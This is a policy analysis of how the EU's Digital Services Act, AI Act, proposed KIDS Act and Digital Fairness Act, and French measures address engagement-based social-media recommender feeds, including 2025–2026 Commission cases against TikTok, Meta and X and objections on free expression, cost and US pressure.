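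For these reasons, Reviglio thinks a choice of algorithms is welcome but not enough. He would add minimum standards for tools that widen what people see, simple controls for novices and more detailed ones for experts, and a say for users in how platforms develop their systems. He also suggests that EU rules could require platforms to promote "authoritative and professional media content", which would guarantee some exposure to journalism even for people who never change a setting. But someone would have to decide which media are authoritative, and that is the kind of power the letter's signatories had hoped to keep away from both companies and the state.

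## How far do European and French rules meet his demands?

Fourquet has no easily found public statement on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the AI Act or French policy towards large technology and AI companies. Descriptions of his book and talks give only general aims, such as more democratic algorithms and a ranking that serves the public interest. Judged by those aims, the DSA improves outside scrutiny considerably and accountability somewhat, but it gives citizens no vote on the ranking and no right to replace it with another supplier's.

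### What the DSA gives and what it leaves to platforms

The DSA puts its strictest duties on very large online platforms, which the European Commission designates once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. YouTube, TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram have all been designated. Of the articles in the table, only Article 27 also applies to smaller platforms, though it generally exempts micro and small companies.

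| Article | What it gives | What it leaves to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 27, disclosure | The main ranking criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, in the terms and conditions | The choice of criteria and their exact weights |
| 34, risk assessment | A yearly study of risks to elections, minors, mental health and more, including the recommender's part in them | The method and the first verdict |
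| 35, mitigation | A duty to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | Which measures to take |
| 37, independent audit | A yearly outside check on compliance | The choice of auditor, and a right to reject advice if it gives reasons |
| 38, feed without profiling | At least one such option for each recommender | How to rank that option, and which feed opens by default |
| 40, data access | Internal data for vetted researchers who study these risks | A right to ask for changes to a request on grounds of security or trade secrets |

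Article 27 would require the platform in the invented example of the economist and the quarrelling commentators to tell users that viewing time and comments both count, and why one matters more. The platform would not have to publish the weight of 10. In *Comment les algorithmes de recommandation apprennent et utilisent les préférences politiques*, Faverjon pairs this duty with Article 26 and summarises that article as a rule against discriminating by sensitive data such as political opinions. But Article 26 covers advertising, not the choice of ordinary posts. It stops companies from targeting adverts at people profiled by their politics. General data protection law still applies to the choice of ordinary posts.

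Article 38's option of a feed without profiling comes closest to a choice of algorithm. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or other traits. The familiar alternative is a list of posts from followed accounts, newest first. A list of the day's most-watched videos, identical for everyone, would probably qualify too, though it might well put the shouting commentators at the top. Users can also easily lose the option. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep the non-profiled feed once they had chosen it, because the apps kept switching them back.

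The same company supplies every option the user can pick. Algorithmic pluralism would need something closer to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology firms, which requires the biggest messaging services to connect with rivals that request it. That duty does not cover social networks.

Articles 34 and 35 regulate ranking most directly, and TikTok's 2025 risk report illustrates how much discretion they leave to platforms. Isola (2026) examined the report in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. TikTok accepted that repeated viewing of similar videos can harm wellbeing even when each video obeys its rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of "online engagement risks", which also included long sessions and social comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the danger it attributes to its recommender.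 TikTok rated the overall risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

TikTok's main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos. The company did not disclose how much repetition it allows, and it supported the lower rating with figures on videos removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, the safeguard works on videos that break no rule, so the number of removed videos cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

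An auditor could object to that kind of evidence, but the platform hires and pays the auditor, who checks whether the company met its legal duties. The DSA gives nobody the task of deciding whether the ranking is good for the public.

Article 40 is the rule most relevant to the gaps in the research on harm. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for access to platforms' internal records. But the article does not oblige a platform to run experiments, so testing different rankings in different regions would still require its consent.

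### What the Commission has done about feeds

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings and hears its defence. The company can also offer commitments, which become binding if the Commission accepts them.

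In August 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw permanently from the EU a scheme that rewarded users of its TikTok Lite app for watching videos, but this did not change the feed. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for its paid blue check marks, its inadequate archive of advertisements and the obstacles it put in researchers' way. That fine didn't concern ranking either, but a month later the Commission extended its investigation of X to the recommender.

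The cases about design moved faster in 2026. In February the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommender broke the DSA, because a constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission made a similar finding against Meta, most likely also preliminary. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the same features plus notifications.

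On 6 November 2026 the European Commission challenged the ranking logic of TikTok's "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the mechanism much as the campaigners do: the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. The February finding had named the recommender only as one of several features that keep people in the app.

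This is the nearest EU enforcement has come to the complaint in Hoang and Fourquet's book. The Commission is worried about long runs of videos on sadness, isolation or body image, but the strongest experiments found that engagement ranking promotes angry political posts, and they found almost nothing on mental health. This weak evidence may matter less in law than in science, because the Commission only has to prove that TikTok assessed the risk badly or did too little about it, not that the feed made anyone ill. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems itself, so it would be difficult for the company to claim it didn't know.

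TikTok can still contest the finding. The Commission opened the case in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this finding, and a company can change its ranking many times in that period. A duty to mitigate also lets the company propose the remedy. TikTok could satisfy the Commission by spacing out sad videos more while still ranking everything else by expected engagement.

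### Why the AI Act adds little

The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers software that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions and recommendations, so it includes machine-learning feeds. But very few of the Act's duties apply to these feeds, because most apply only to particular uses.

The most relevant rule is Article 5, in force since February 2025, which bans certain manipulative systems. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour. The techniques must do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's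 social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It would be hard to apply this rule to an ordinary engagement ranking. Showing someone a quarrel because they will probably watch it is not obviously deceptive, and the measured changes in political feeling, a point or two on a 100-point scale, look small for "significant harm". A feed that kept sending self-harm videos to a distressed 14-year-old would be a much stronger case. Even then, a regulator would find the DSA easier to use, since the regulator would only have to judge whether the platform handled the risk properly.

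The Act also sets heavier duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, for uses it classes as high-risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put the recommenders of very large social networks on that list, but the final law left them out. Its high-risk list does include systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but a general feed has no such declared purpose, whatever its effects. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This makes little difference to social-media feeds, which were not due to face those duties.

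### Two proposals from autumn 2026

The Commission has since proposed two further laws. These proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). Both still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September, attracted attention mainly for its minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that children between 13 and 15 could use limited accounts through their parents for up to an hour a day. Dreyer (2026) argues in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the age limit is a very small part of the draft, which has over 40 articles and a long list of compulsory design rules.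 Those design rules could matter more for recommenders than the age limit. Article 28 of the DSA already requires platforms to protect minors, and Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the article call for adapting recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content. But those guidelines are not binding.

The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would protect adults as well. It would forbid traders to run interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) compares this rule with a similar one in the DSA that applies only to online platforms. A less noticed clause, which may matter more for feeds, would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects, as Sibony, Esposito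 and colleagues point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). On that reading, a design that distorts the decision to keep scrolling could be unfair even if the user pays nothing.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes the main remedy for addictive features as an off switch. Isola expects it to cover features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes much of the proposal in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but objects that it leaves too much to users. The Belgian students barely used the controls on their news site, which is a reason to take this objection seriously. Turning these features off by default would help more people than adding a switch. Neither approach would change the order of the posts or let someone use Tournesol's ranking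 on YouTube.

### What France can do

France has limited power over these companies. Arcom, the regulator for broadcasting and online communication, coordinates enforcement of the DSA in France. But the Commission enforces the special duties of very large platforms, and it shares responsibility for most of their other duties with Ireland's regulator, because Google, Meta, TikTok and X have their European headquarters there. Arcom can collect complaints, pass cases on and help French researchers apply for data, but it cannot fine YouTube for how it ranks videos. EU law also restricts the general obligations that France may impose on a company established in another member state.

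French proposals on recommenders have therefore often been requests to Brussels. On 8 January 2024, thirteen deputies called for regulation of the algorithms that recommend content on social networks, in *Proposition de résolution européenne visant à réguler les algorithmes* (Seitlinger, Brun and colleagues, 2024). The text opens with Spinoza's remark that we judge a thing good because we desire it, which is relevant to systems that learn what people want and may also change it. Even if it passes, a European resolution only expresses the National Assembly's view and is not binding.

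Alombert's note two months later made a more concrete proposal. She calls for several recommendation systems based on varied criteria and on users' own judgements, according to a press release from the note's publisher, the Conseil national du numérique (2024), which could only advise. Her proposal is very close to what Tournesol does, and further from the DSA than anything in the Commission's cases.

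More recently, French politicians have concentrated on age. In September 2025 a National Assembly inquiry into TikTok's effects on minors recommended a ban on social media below 15 and a night-time curfew for older teenagers. Smalley counts France among the countries that have introduced such a ban or plan to. In a colloquium transcript published by the child-protection association e-Enfance (2026), one speaker described a girl who discovered social media at fifteen and a half, saw shocking content, fell into severe depression and took her own life within months. An age limit of 15 would not have protected her, and it would not protect anyone else above that age. The speaker concluded that "the real subject" was the regulation of algorithms, though one case cannot establish what the feed caused.

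France can use its own criminal law against platforms without going through the EU. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation into X over suspected manipulation of its algorithm, and investigators searched the company's Paris offices in February 2026. A prosecution could punish deliberate tampering, but criminal law is poorly suited to dealing with a ranking that works as its engineers intended.

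### Objections to stricter rules

The free-expression objection is strongest where the DSA is most ambitious. The videos in the TikTok case are mostly lawful, and a regulator that presses a company to show fewer of them influences who gets heard. Someone who posts honestly about depression might lose an audience without breaking any rule. Civilization Works (2025), a campaigning organisation hostile to the DSA, goes much further and warns that France and the EU could soon force platforms to censor Americans. Its main example is Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for digital rules, who threatened Elon Musk with sanctions over an interview with Donald Trump. Breton published his letter hours before the interview, which arguably makes it worse, because he was warning against amplifying a conversation nobody had yet heard. The Commission distanced itself from the letter. Still, "negative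 effects on civic discourse", one of the risks in Article 34, is vague enough for another official to try the same.

One reply is that ranking by engagement already determines who gets heard, so speech isn't free of interference even without regulation. *La liberté d'expression selon la Tech* (Broca, 2024) likewise disputes the idea of free expression that American technology executives promote. The reply answers the claim that regulation disturbs a neutral system, but it doesn't show that a government's influence would be better than a company's. Rules on disclosure, data access and user choice mostly avoid this problem because they favour no subject or opinion, whereas risk mitigation requires someone to decide which lawful content is dangerous in large amounts.

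Cost is a more ordinary complaint. The DSA limits it by reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, but the Digital Fairness Act would apply to every trader with an online interface, and the 12 months it proposes for redesign are short, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, Domínguez de Olazábal reports. That figure includes the value of lost time, so it depends on how much scrolling the Commission counts as lost. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) accepts that the European model is criticised as bureaucratic and inefficient, and proposes to make it work better instead of cutting it back. Duplication is a reasonable worry, since the DSA, the AI Act and two new proposals all affect the same feeds.

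The United States has also applied pressure. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice-President J.D. Vance attacked European digital rules. Regnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, describes his speech as a demand that Europe fall into line. In September 2025, Civilization Works claimed that European "censorship" was the main obstacle in trade talks with Washington. In December, weeks after the fine on X, the US government barred Breton and four European campaigners from entering the country.

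Defenders of the rules can answer that the threats did not stop enforcement, since the Commission later brought findings against Meta and TikTok in 2026. It is much harder to know whether the threats slowed enforcement or kept fines down. The Commission's most direct action against engagement ranking has so far targeted a company with a Chinese parent. A final decision against Meta or X on the same grounds would better test whether the threats weakened enforcement.
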